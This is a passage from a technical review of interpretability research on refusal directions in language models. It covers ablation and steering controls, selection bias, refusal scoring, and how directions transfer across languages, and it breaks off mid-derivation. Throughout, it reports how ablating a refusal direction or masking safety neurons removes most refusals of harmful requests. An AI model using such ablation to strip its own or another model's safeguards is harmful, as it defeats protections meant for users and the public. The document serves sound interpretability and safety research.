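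Reblitz-Richardson used both kinds of control in a test of refusal in OLMo-3 7B, removing one direction at a time from the output of layer 16. The unmodified model refused 62 of 100 harmful requests. Removing each of five random directions changed no decisions, and removing a direction for the speaker's persona changed one. Removing a direction for moral judgement changed 12, all from compliance to refusal.

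Removing the refusal direction changed 50 decisions, mostly in the unexpected direction. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, so the refusal rate rose to 78%. The controls show that noise alone doesn't explain these changes. They also show why researchers should count changes in both directions, since the net increase of 16 refusals hides most of the effect. The standard method ablates at every layer, so this result doesn't contradict the original study.

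Two other controls are easier to build than a new contrast. One uses random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, as in the earlier cosine tests. The other shuffles the labels on the original prompts and extracts a direction by the same method as before. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both and explains that covariance-matched directions test whether any typical direction in activation space would have the effect, while shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it.

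Comparing a refusal direction with covariance-matched random directions can overturn a result. Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that a harmful request was harmless. As the argument got stronger, the projection onto the refusal direction moved towards compliance by about one standard deviation. But the projections onto about one in five of 500 covariance-matched random directions moved further, so the movement wasn't specific to the refusal direction.

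Shuffled labels can fail as a control because the shuffled vector may still contain the confound. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, a vector extracted with shuffled labels changed every answer on the test items from "entailment" to "contradiction", while random noise of the same length had no effect. The paper attributes this to the strong link between answers and outcomes in the data, but shuffling should break that link on average. Rescaling the vector to a fixed length probably contributed by enlarging the small random difference that shuffling leaves between the two groups' averages. That difference tends to be largest along the axis where the examples vary most, which here was probably the answer label.

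The same problem can arise with harmful and harmless prompts. Let $r$ be the real difference-in-means vector and $V$ the noise variance per prompt, as before. If we randomly reassign all the prompts to two equal sets, the new vector has a typical cosine with $r$, positive or negative, of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|r\|^2/4}{V + \|r\|^2/4}}$$

ignoring any noise along $r$ itself. At the noise level estimated earlier for Gemma-2 9B, where $V$ is about $1.4\,\|r\|^2$, this is 0.39. A purely random direction in that model would have a typical cosine of about 0.02. Researchers can avoid the problem by putting equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each shuffled set, so that $r$ cancels.

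Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also uses control vectors matched on how much they change the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, measured by KL divergence. In tests on four models and seven behaviours, including refusal, the real steering vectors substantially outperformed these controls, as well as random vectors of equal length and vectors from shuffled labels.

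### Choosing the best of many candidates

The standard method picks the candidate that scores best on validation prompts. Because the scores are noisy and there are many of them, the best score is usually partly due to chance. Suppose all 160 candidates for Llama-3 8B truly left a refusal rate of 50%, and researchers measured each on 32 prompts, with a standard error of 8.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best candidate would have an expected measured refusal rate of about 26%, which is 2.7 standard errors below the true rate.

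Choosing the best of 160 candidate directions by their scores on the validation prompts makes the winner's score too high on those prompts. This bias would be smaller for real candidates than for independent ones, because real candidates share the same prompts and neighbouring layers give similar directions. Testing the chosen direction on new prompts removes the bias. Any comparison on the validation prompts should select the control the same way, because the best of 160 random directions will also look better than a single random direction.

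Raj is unusually careful to separate selection from testing, choosing the layer and steering strength on validation data and keeping them fixed for the final test. Each question offers two answers, and the score is the probability the model gives to the one that shows the behaviour. Gains on the validation questions predicted gains on new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

Side effects were less predictable. Raj also limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks. On new data, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both improved the behaviour and stayed within a limit of one percentage point, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. The one-point test is strict, since sampling error alone can approach a point with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per benchmark.

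When Itai and colleagues measured how the effect changes with steering strength, they used the layer with the largest effect for each direction and measure. They apparently chose that layer using the same questions they tested on, which probably exaggerates the effects. They did this for directions from both matched and unmatched prompts, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than the absolute effect sizes.

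*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a more direct overlap between tuning and test prompts. The study tried 180 combinations of ablation strength, layer and direction type to stop Qwen3 8B from refusing questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. Four of the eight Tiananmen test prompts were also used to choose the ablation strength.

New prompts can't reveal a confound that they share with the old ones. Raj draws validation and test questions from the same sources, and Itai and colleagues do the same with their training and test pairs. Researchers who extract a refusal direction from AdvBench and Alpaca should also test it on harmful requests about everyday topics and harmless requests about alarming ones, both from other datasets. They shouldn't use any of the results to choose the direction.

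COSMIC, the method of Siu and colleagues, selects a direction without looking at the model's replies. For each of the usual candidates, it adds the vector to harmless prompts and ablates it from harmful ones, then looks at the tenth of the layers where harmful and harmless prompts are least similar. The score is

$$S = \cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average activations on harmless and harmful prompts, $\bar a_{+}$ is the harmless average after addition, and $\bar b_{-}$ is the harmful average after ablation. The best candidate makes each set look most like the other.

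Selecting a candidate direction with a score that doesn't measure refusal worked about as well as selecting one by refusal tokens. In most models, it still found an effective direction when a system prompt made the model refuse every validation prompt. The chosen candidate's refusal rate is also less likely to be due to luck, since refusal wasn't used to select it.

But COSMIC doesn't protect against confounds and can even favour them. In the earlier example, the harmful prompts are at $(2, 3, 1)$ on the axes for refusal, topic and length, and the harmless ones are at zero. Suppose all prompts also share a component of 5 along a fourth axis. The confounded vector $(2, 3, 1)$ turns each average into the other and gets the maximum score of 2. The pure refusal vector $(2, 0, 0)$ leaves the topic and length differences in place and scores only 1.71.

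### Ablating to zero or to the harmless average

Ablation sets the projection onto the refusal direction to zero, which makes sense if zero means "no refusal", but harmless prompts can have an average projection far from zero. Suppose harmless prompts average 8 and harmful ones 12. Ablation then moves the harmful prompts by 12 on average, three times the difference between the sets, to a value that ordinary prompts may never produce. It also moves the harmless prompts by 8 on average.

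Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed using the harmless average as the reference point instead:

$$x' = x - \hat r\hat r^{\top}x + \hat r\hat r^{\top}\nu$$

Here $\nu$ is the average activation on harmless prompts. In the example, harmful prompts now move by 4, and harmless ones don't move on average. Adding the difference-in-means vector $r$ afterwards sets every prompt's projection to the harmful average. Ordinary activation addition would instead push harmful prompts beyond that average.

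The clearest case was RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which produced strings of numbers and word fragments when the direction was ablated to zero but coherent text when it was ablated to the harmless average. This was one model out of ten, and Marshall and colleagues chose the layer by inspecting the results, but it shows that a failed ablation doesn't always mean the direction is bad.

Later results varied by model. Using directions chosen by COSMIC, Siu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 78% of harmful test prompts after ablation to the harmless average, but to fewer than half after ablation to zero. Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers more often after ablation to zero, at about 90%, than after ablation to the harmless average, at 81%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference point, because the researchers ablated to zero at every layer but to the harmless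 average at only one, and the selected directions could also differ.

Strength raises a similar question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* multiplies the subtracted component by a factor $\alpha$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\hat r\hat r^{\top}x$$

Only $\alpha = 1$ removes the component. At $\alpha = 2$, its sign flipped, but most refusals remained. The refusals stopped at $\alpha = 8$, where the component was −7 times its original value. That is strong steering in the opposite direction, so the result doesn't show that the model needed the component in order to refuse.

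### What counts as a refusal

Phrase matching takes little compute but makes predictable mistakes. Siu and colleagues point out that a check for the opening word "I" would count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss "Here's why I cannot help". Searching the whole reply for apologies fixes the second case, but also wrongly flags replies that apologise and then answer.

Marshall and colleagues instead asked Llama 3 70B whether each reply was a refusal. A judge model can recognise refusals in unfamiliar wording, but the result depends on the question asked. Itai and colleagues used the larger GPT-OSS-120B to detect whether a model had declined to answer. This judge didn't assess fluency or correctness, as they note, so they also marked every setting in which more than 10% of the replies had collapsed, for example into repeated tokens. Collapse was common in the early layers and at the highest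 strength.

Incoherent replies are especially hard to score because two common measures treat them in opposite ways. Suppose that ablation leaves 40 refusals, 30 harmful answers and 30 strings of gibberish from 100 harmful requests. A phrase matcher counts the gibberish as compliance because it contains no apology, which gives a compliance rate of 60%. A judge that looks for harmful content gives 30%. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and gibberish separately, in the control runs as well, solves this problem.

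Even coherent replies can be hard to classify. In the OLMo-3 test that removed the refusal direction at one layer, Reblitz-Richardson checked the replies' length and repetitiveness and found both normal. But all 17 replies that changed from refusal to compliance were redirects like "Certainly, however". A stricter judge might not count any of them as compliance.

The refusal rate before the intervention also limits how large an effect the test can show. If a model already answers many harmful requests, as some do in certain languages, ablation has less room to increase compliance. Likewise, steering can't increase refusals in a model that always refuses.

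### Testing a vector where the model already succeeds

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* uses cross-rule transfer to check whether a vector only promotes one answer. The test applies the vector to related problems that the model already solves. If the vector only promotes one answer, the model should start getting these problems wrong, which a real improvement in reasoning should not cause.

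The test case was the entailment task described earlier. Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" every time, so it missed every contradiction. A vector contrasting its successes with its failures seemed to fix this, giving 100% accuracy, as long as the researchers applied it only to problem types where the right answer was "contradiction".

When the vector was then applied to 500 problems where "entailment" was correct, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" in 298 cases. Other checks suggested that the vector mostly carried a label preference. Directly raising the label's score gave the same accuracy as adding the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. Adding the vector only at the final answer reproduced the whole improvement, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning had no effect.

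The paper's evidence on steering strength is inconsistent. It states that no strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but its own results list 100% accuracy on the full benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If those figures are right, weaker steering solved both kinds of problem, and the transfer test partly measured the effect of steering too strongly.

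The test needs some adaptation for refusal, because adding a refusal direction is meant to make the model refuse harmless requests, so those refusals don't count as damage. A more useful check would be to ask harmless yes-or-no questions, such as whether penguins can fly, and tell the model to reply with one word. If adding the vector pushes the answers towards "no", or ablating it pushes them towards "yes", the vector carries a general bias towards "no". Researchers could also ablate the vector and ask the model to translate an apology or quote a refusal, to test whether ablation only makes certain phrases less likely.

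### Swapping activations between matched requests

Steering can push activations far outside their normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the steering vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between activations on failed and successful prompts. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. A vector can therefore control behaviour without recreating anything that the model normally does at that layer.

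An interchange test instead patches in values from a real prompt, in this case a matched request:

$$x_A' = x_A + P\,(x_B - x_A)$$

The activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ come from the two requests, and $P$ keeps only the component in a chosen subspace. If $P$ keeps everything, the whole activation is swapped. Comparing a restricted swap with the full one shows how much of the effect that subspace accounts for.

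Reblitz-Richardson used this test to find out what information OLMo-3 7B relies on when it refuses. The matched requests had similar wording but called for opposite moral judgements, such as planning how to embezzle an employer's money and planning how to handle it honestly. The swaps changed what reached the token just before the reply, and Reblitz-Richardson measured the projections at that token onto the refusal direction and onto a direction for moral judgement.

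The first run had 23 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson then wrote 48 more, of which 19 passed a check that the model already distinguished the two requests, for a total of 42. The swaps used increasingly large subspaces, built from differences between moral and neutral text. The table gives the effect of each as a share of the full swap's effect:

| Dimensions swapped | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
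|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping only one direction for harm reproduced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, while swapping random subspaces reproduced almost none of it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on the perception of harm but not on most other moral content. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16-dimensional moral subspace.

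The difference between the two columns is uncertain, because the only confidence interval reported for the contrast between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the contrast would take about 140 pairs. The test also measured projections instead of replies. If the refusal direction contains a confound, a swap can move the projection by changing the confound, without changing how likely the model is to refuse. OLMo-3 would be a poor model for testing behaviour on requests like these, because it refused only about 17% even at the highest level of harmful intent.

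The result doesn't hold for every model either. In Llama-3.1 8B, swapping the moral subspace at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so refusal there seems to depend on much broader moral content. Swapping in harmful content at layer 16 moved the refusal projection consistently, but swapping it out did not, apparently because earlier layers had already determined the refusal. A swap made that late can fail to change the outcome even if the component mattered earlier, so a null result needs a second test at an earlier layer.

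## Does a refusal direction transfer between languages?

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language, because developers concentrate safety training on English and a few other widely used languages. A refusal direction extracted from English prompts might still work in other languages. If removing it also stops refusals in Thai, the model probably relies on some of the same internal mechanisms to refuse in both languages.

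### Ablation and addition in 14 languages

To test this, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the PolyRefuse dataset for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They took harmful and harmless prompts from the same collections as the original study's training prompts and used Google Translate to translate them into 13 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Each language has 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts, plus 572 harmful test prompts.

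The researchers followed the English extraction procedure but identified the usual opening tokens of a refusal separately for each language. They also dropped harmful training prompts that the model seemed likely to answer in that language. To score a reply, they translated it back into English and used WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals.

Before any intervention, compliance with harmful requests varied widely by language. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B complied less often, at 0.4%, 7.9% and 56.6% respectively.

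Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language tested, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. In three models, ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction also removed most refusals in the other languages, with compliance near or above 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred well too.

Ablating other vectors didn't have the same effect, at least in English. In Llama-3.1 8B, ablating the chosen direction reduced the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while ablating two other difference-in-means candidates left it at 100% and 55%. A comparable control would have been useful in the other languages, especially those the model handles poorly.

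Wang and colleagues also added the English, German and Thai directions to activations on harmful prompts. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Ablating the Yoruba direction had little effect on most other languages, though it worked somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

"Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages" concludes that refusal directions are universal across languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests, which it calls "safety-aligned". It applies this term loosely. Its table of baseline compliance highlights rates above 10%, and Qwen2.5 7B exceeded that in all three non-English source languages, with 13.5% in German, 14.9% in Chinese and 21.0% in Thai. Directions from these languages still transferred, so the result doesn't seem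 to require near-perfect refusal in the source language.

### Similar directions, uneven separation

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the geometry of the refusal directions, which they describe as approximately parallel across languages. The direction from one language had a high cosine similarity with the difference-in-means vectors from the others, particularly around the layer where they extracted it.

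However, they didn't compare the cosines with a null distribution. Since unrelated directions can look similar at the template tokens, only cosines well above chance are good evidence of a shared direction.

If the directions are nearly parallel, why do models refuse so much less often in some languages? Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

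$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the prompt's average distance to others in its own group, and $b$ is its average distance to prompts in the other group. An average near 1 means two compact, distant clusters, and an average near 0 means that they overlap. The table gives baseline compliance followed by the silhouette score:

| Language | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
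| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the highest compliance. Llama separates harmful from harmless prompts less well in German than in Yoruba, yet it refuses almost all harmful prompts in German. Separation by this measure therefore can't be the main reason for the failures in Yoruba. The silhouette score uses distances in every direction, but the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction probably matters more.

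### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse that was clearly low-resource, meaning it has little text and few tools for building language models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

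High baselines make ablation results hard to interpret. Ablating the English direction raised compliance to 99.8% in Belarusian and 99.1% in Tajik, which are gains of 75 and 7 percentage points. The direction didn't necessarily work ten times better in Belarusian. Compliance in Tajik simply couldn't rise by more than 8 points. This is a ceiling effect, and Ivanova corrects for it by dividing the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

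$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A $\Delta$ of 1 means ablation removed every remaining refusal, 0 means no net change, and a negative value means compliance fell. Ablating the English direction gives a $\Delta$ of 1.00 in Belarusian and 0.89 in Tajik.

The correction matters most for the Bashkir direction. After ablating it, the model answered 72.2% of harmful prompts in Bashkir. This looks like a successful ablation, since a model that refuses reliably would answer almost none of them. But the model had answered 87.9% before the intervention, so

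$$\Delta = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = \frac{-0.157}{0.121} \approx -1.30$$

Removing the supposed refusal direction more than doubled the model's refusals, from about 69 to 159 of the 572 test prompts.

This table gives compliance after ablation for every combination, with $\Delta$ in brackets:

| Source of the direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
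|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English and Belarusian directions transferred broadly, although the Belarusian direction had only a weak effect on Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions failed even in their own languages. However, the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, and sampling error can't explain changes that large. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language tested is therefore too strong for Tajik.

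The normalised measure divides the Bashkir results by 0.121, which makes any error in them about eight times larger. For the Belarusian direction on Bashkir prompts, the 95% confidence interval for compliance runs from 86.9% to 92.1%. Even if we treat the baseline as exact, $\Delta$ could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.35, so we can't tell whether the direction had any effect.

Negative values are also on a different scale from positive ones. $\Delta$ can't exceed 1, but in Bashkir it could fall as low as −7.3. When compliance falls, it makes more sense to divide by the baseline. The Bashkir direction reduced compliance in Bashkir by 0.157/0.879, or about 18%, a modest but real effect that is the opposite of the intended one. It might reflect damage to the model's Bashkir rather than a change in refusal. Checking the replies for coherence would help settle this.

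Addition avoids the ceiling, because high baseline compliance leaves room for a decrease. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, which are relative decreases of 96%, 53% and 53%. The Yoruba result in Gemma, from 58% to 28%, is a relative decrease of 52%. So adding the English direction cut compliance by about half in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, where models seldom refuse. Adding the Bashkir and Tajik directions would have tested them better than ablation did, but Ivanova added only the English one.

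### Why a direction from Bashkir might fail

Removing the English refusal direction stopped about four-fifths of the model's few refusals in Bashkir, and adding it produced many more. This suggests that the model has a usable refusal mechanism for Bashkir.

It's more likely that the Bashkir prompts give a poor estimate of the direction. In the earlier formula $h + (p-q)f$, the refusal component shrinks as the model refuses a smaller share $p$ of the harmful prompts. That share is about 0.95 in English and 0.12 in Bashkir, so if the model refuses almost no harmless prompts in either language, the refusal component is only about an eighth as large in the Bashkir vector as in the English one.

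The filter that drops prompts the model seems likely to answer should prevent this, but it can require many more harmful prompts. If its results matched WildGuard's, finding 128 refused prompts would take about 1,060 harmful prompts in Bashkir and 1,600 in Tajik. With fewer refused prompts, the estimate gets noisier. The method also needs examples of refusals to find their usual opening tokens.

The choice of layer may also matter. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English and Belarusian directions, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one. Across the network, the Bashkir signal aligned best with English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. Silhouette scores at layer 30 were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. That order fits the transfer results better than the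 scores from the 14-language study do, but scores at a layer chosen for English may understate the separation in the other languages.

The behavioural results support the claim that a direction from a language in which the model usually refuses will often remove refusals in other languages, including some in which refusals are rare. They don't show that directions from all languages are interchangeable, or what the transferable direction represents. Every prompt set is a translation of the same English requests, so the direction could reflect their shared topics.

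It is unclear how far the exceptions generalise. Ivanova tested one model and only two source languages in which it rarely refuses. Both languages have very little training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of rare refusals. All three added languages also use the Cyrillic alphabet. A useful next test would be a low-resource language in which the model refuses reliably.

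### Shared safety pathways

Another approach is to look for the parts of the network that support refusal in several languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared English with nine other languages. They first found MLP neurons that contributed strongly to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary replies. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changed the other. They call these links safety pathways, and a pathway is shared if it appears in both English and the other language.

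To test the shared pathways, they replaced the activations of the neurons involved with their averages on benign prompts. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random pathways. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, according to GPT-4o:

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | Random pathways masked | Shared pathways masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |
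| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

On Ivanova's measure, masking the shared pathways closed 88% of the available gap for Qwen on AdvBench-x but only 31% for Llama. On MultiJail, it closed 63% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. Refusal in other languages therefore seems to rely heavily on components shared with English for Qwen, but much less for Llama.

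Like random-direction controls, this control is fairly weak because the random pathways match the shared ones in number but not in influence. Oddly, in the Qwen results, masking all of a language's safety pathways raised the AdvBench-x figure to only 82.7%, less than masking just the shared ones did.

An earlier study of individual neurons, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It identified safety neurons in the attention layers, where fewer than 0.3% of neurons were shared with English. Masking the shared ones raised Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench-x from 18.1% to 27.6%, while masking random neurons gave a rate of 18.4%. Masking all of a language's safety neurons raised the rate by 25.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the shared ones, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. The difference is large, even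 though the two averages cover slightly different sets of languages.

Both studies show that some of the same components help produce refusals in several languages, which would explain why a refusal direction can transfer, but neither study tested one. Miao and colleagues note that overlap isn't enough, because the shared components must also push the model the same way in both languages. Their measurements suggest that the shared components do this, since safety directions restricted to the shared pathways were more similar across languages than those restricted to random pathways.

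### Shared harm, uneven refusal

A model can represent harm similarly in several languages without refusing equally often in all of them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* compared harmful prompts with matched benign ones in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90, and those for the Indian languages averaged 0.95 with each other. Adding the harm direction throughout the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length.

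Sarvam-30B routes each token through a few of its many small networks, called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but no more than expected by chance at layer 18. The model also wrote 90% to 95% of its reasoning in English characters when answering in Indian languages. In a model like this, a refusal direction extracted from English prompts might transfer partly because the model is reasoning in English.

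Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found much less similarity between languages. They translated 385 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into 17 languages and trained probes for harmfulness. The angle between the English and non-English probe subspaces, which would be 0° if they were identical, was 40° to 65° for high-resource languages and about 85° to 90° for the lowest-resource ones, such as Yoruba and Guaraní.

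Some of that difference may come from the probes. With only 385 pairs and thousands of activation dimensions, many probes can separate the training prompts. Two probes trained on separate halves of the English data might also be far apart, and the angle between them would be the right baseline.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along a main refusal direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages, but was close to zero in the lowest-resource ones. This fits the idea that the direction exists but receives too little signal in those languages. The transfer partly results from the method, though, because the researchers optimised the direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts in non-English languages as well as in English.

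How much languages share also depends on the model and layer. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the five features that best predicted harmful replies and the five that best predicted safe ones in each of eight languages. In Qwen2.5 7B's late layers, the overlap between Arabic and Russian harm features averaged 0.515, where 1 means identical sets. English overlapped least with the other languages, at most 0.125 in the late layers of any of the three models. This is surprising because English directions transfer well, but five features may be too few to capture what the languages share, and English was the only language whose prompts weren't translations.

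In one experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed the safe-reply features for Vietnamese and replaced its harm features with the Chinese ones. Harmful replies fell by 4 points in Qwen, but the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 points. An intervention on safety features can therefore change the language of the reply too. The PolyRefuse researchers translated replies into English before scoring them, so their compliance rates wouldn't reveal such a change.

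## Can dataset construction make a direction look language-agnostic?

A language-agnostic direction works the same way whatever the prompt's language. How researchers distribute languages between the harmful and harmless prompts can make a direction look language-agnostic when it isn't, or the reverse. Translating one set of English prompts into every language can also produce nearly parallel directions, even if the model refuses through unrelated mechanisms in each language.

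### Language offsets

Suppose that every prompt in a language shifts the activation by the same vector $o$, the language offset. If a share $s$ of a prompt set is in English and the rest is in Thai, the average activation contains $s\,o_{\text{English}} + (1-s)\,o_{\text{Thai}}$. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one leaves

$$(s_{\text{harmful}} - s_{\text{harmless}})\,(o_{\text{English}} - o_{\text{Thai}})$$

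If both prompt sets are entirely in Thai, or have the same mix of languages, the language offset between them is zero. This is true for any model, so a refusal direction with no language offset is not evidence that the model refuses in a language-agnostic way. Matching the languages also removes only the constant shift between them. If the model represents harm differently in Thai, the Thai direction will still differ from the English one.

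The opposite error arises when the language mix differs between the harmful and harmless sets. If 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones are in English, the extracted direction includes 0.6 times the difference between the two language offsets. Suppose that refusal shifts activations by 2 units, and that English and Thai prompts are 10 units apart along a perpendicular axis. The extracted vector is then $(2, 6)$, and its cosine with the refusal axis is only 0.32. A harmless English prompt at $(0, 10)$ has a projection of 9.5 onto this vector, compared with 0.6 for a harmful Thai prompt at $(2, 0)$. A researcher could easily conclude that the model's refusal mechanism is tied to English, although the association comes only from the dataset.

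This can happen by accident when researchers label prompts by the model's behaviour. In the PolyRefuse tests, Llama-3.1 8B refused 98.1% of harmful prompts in English and 17.1% in Yoruba. If researchers pooled equal numbers of these prompts from each language and contrasted the refused ones with the answered ones, the refused set would be 85% English and the answered set 2% English. About 83% of the difference between the two languages' offsets would enter the direction, even though the requests were the same in both languages.

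Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, avoid this by centring the labels within each language. They study harmful tool calls, in which a model proposes to run a function such as one that filters job candidates by neighbourhood. Their direction is

$$\tilde d = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}\left(z_{i,l} - \bar z_l\right)x_{i,l}$$

where $x_{i,l}$ is the activation for prompt $i$ in language $l$, $z_{i,l}$ is the share of sampled replies with a harmful call, $\bar z_l$ is the average share for that language, and $N_l$ is the number of prompts. The weights in each language add up to zero, so a constant offset cancels even if the model misbehaves far more often in one language than in another.

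### How strongly models encode language

The offset of 10 and refusal shift of 2 are invented, but models do encode language strongly. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to one language. In Llama-3.1 8B, it kept features active on all 100 sample sentences in a language and discarded those also consistently active on random token sequences. Typically fewer than five features per language remained. Ablating the strongest two made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected other languages. The largest effects were mostly in later layers.

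English was the exception, in that its strongest feature was barely active and ablating the English features changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in the model. If so, checking a refusal direction for an "English" component could miss a confound between English and Thai, which might show up mainly as a negative Thai component.

Language directions also control which language the model writes in. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found the principal component that best separated two languages and added it to the activations at one layer. In Qwen3.5 2B, replies to English prompts became 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. Ablating the component at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 17.6%, as the model reverted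 to English.

In one example, the unsteered Llama 3.2 1B refused a harmful request in Spanish. With steering, it still refused, but in English. This suggests that a vector could have a large language-related component that doesn't affect the refusal rate, though a single example can't establish that language and refusal are independent. Researchers should therefore record the language of replies before and after ablation, ideally before translating them for a judge.

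### How translation copies a confound

Keeping each prompt set in one language removes the offset, but not any difference in topic between the harmful and harmless prompts. If researchers translate the same requests into every language, they copy that difference into each one.

Suppose that a model refuses in languages A and B by unrelated means, along perpendicular unit vectors $u_A$ and $u_B$. The harmful prompts in both languages also differ from the harmless ones by 3 units along a shared topic axis $t$. The two directions are

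$$r_A = u_A + 3t, \qquad r_B = u_B + 3t$$

Their dot product is 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.9. More generally, if the topic component is $k$ times as large as the refusal component, and the refusal components have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, then

$$\cos(r_A, r_B) = \frac{k^2 + \rho}{k^2 + 1}$$

With $k = 3$, the cosine would be 0.8 even if the two refusal components pointed in opposite directions.

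Ablation gives a different picture. A typical harmful prompt in language B has the activation $u_B + 3t$, leaving out the baseline. Ablating $r_A$ gives

$$x' = u_B + 3t - \frac{9}{10}(u_A + 3t) = u_B + 0.3\,t - 0.9\,u_A$$

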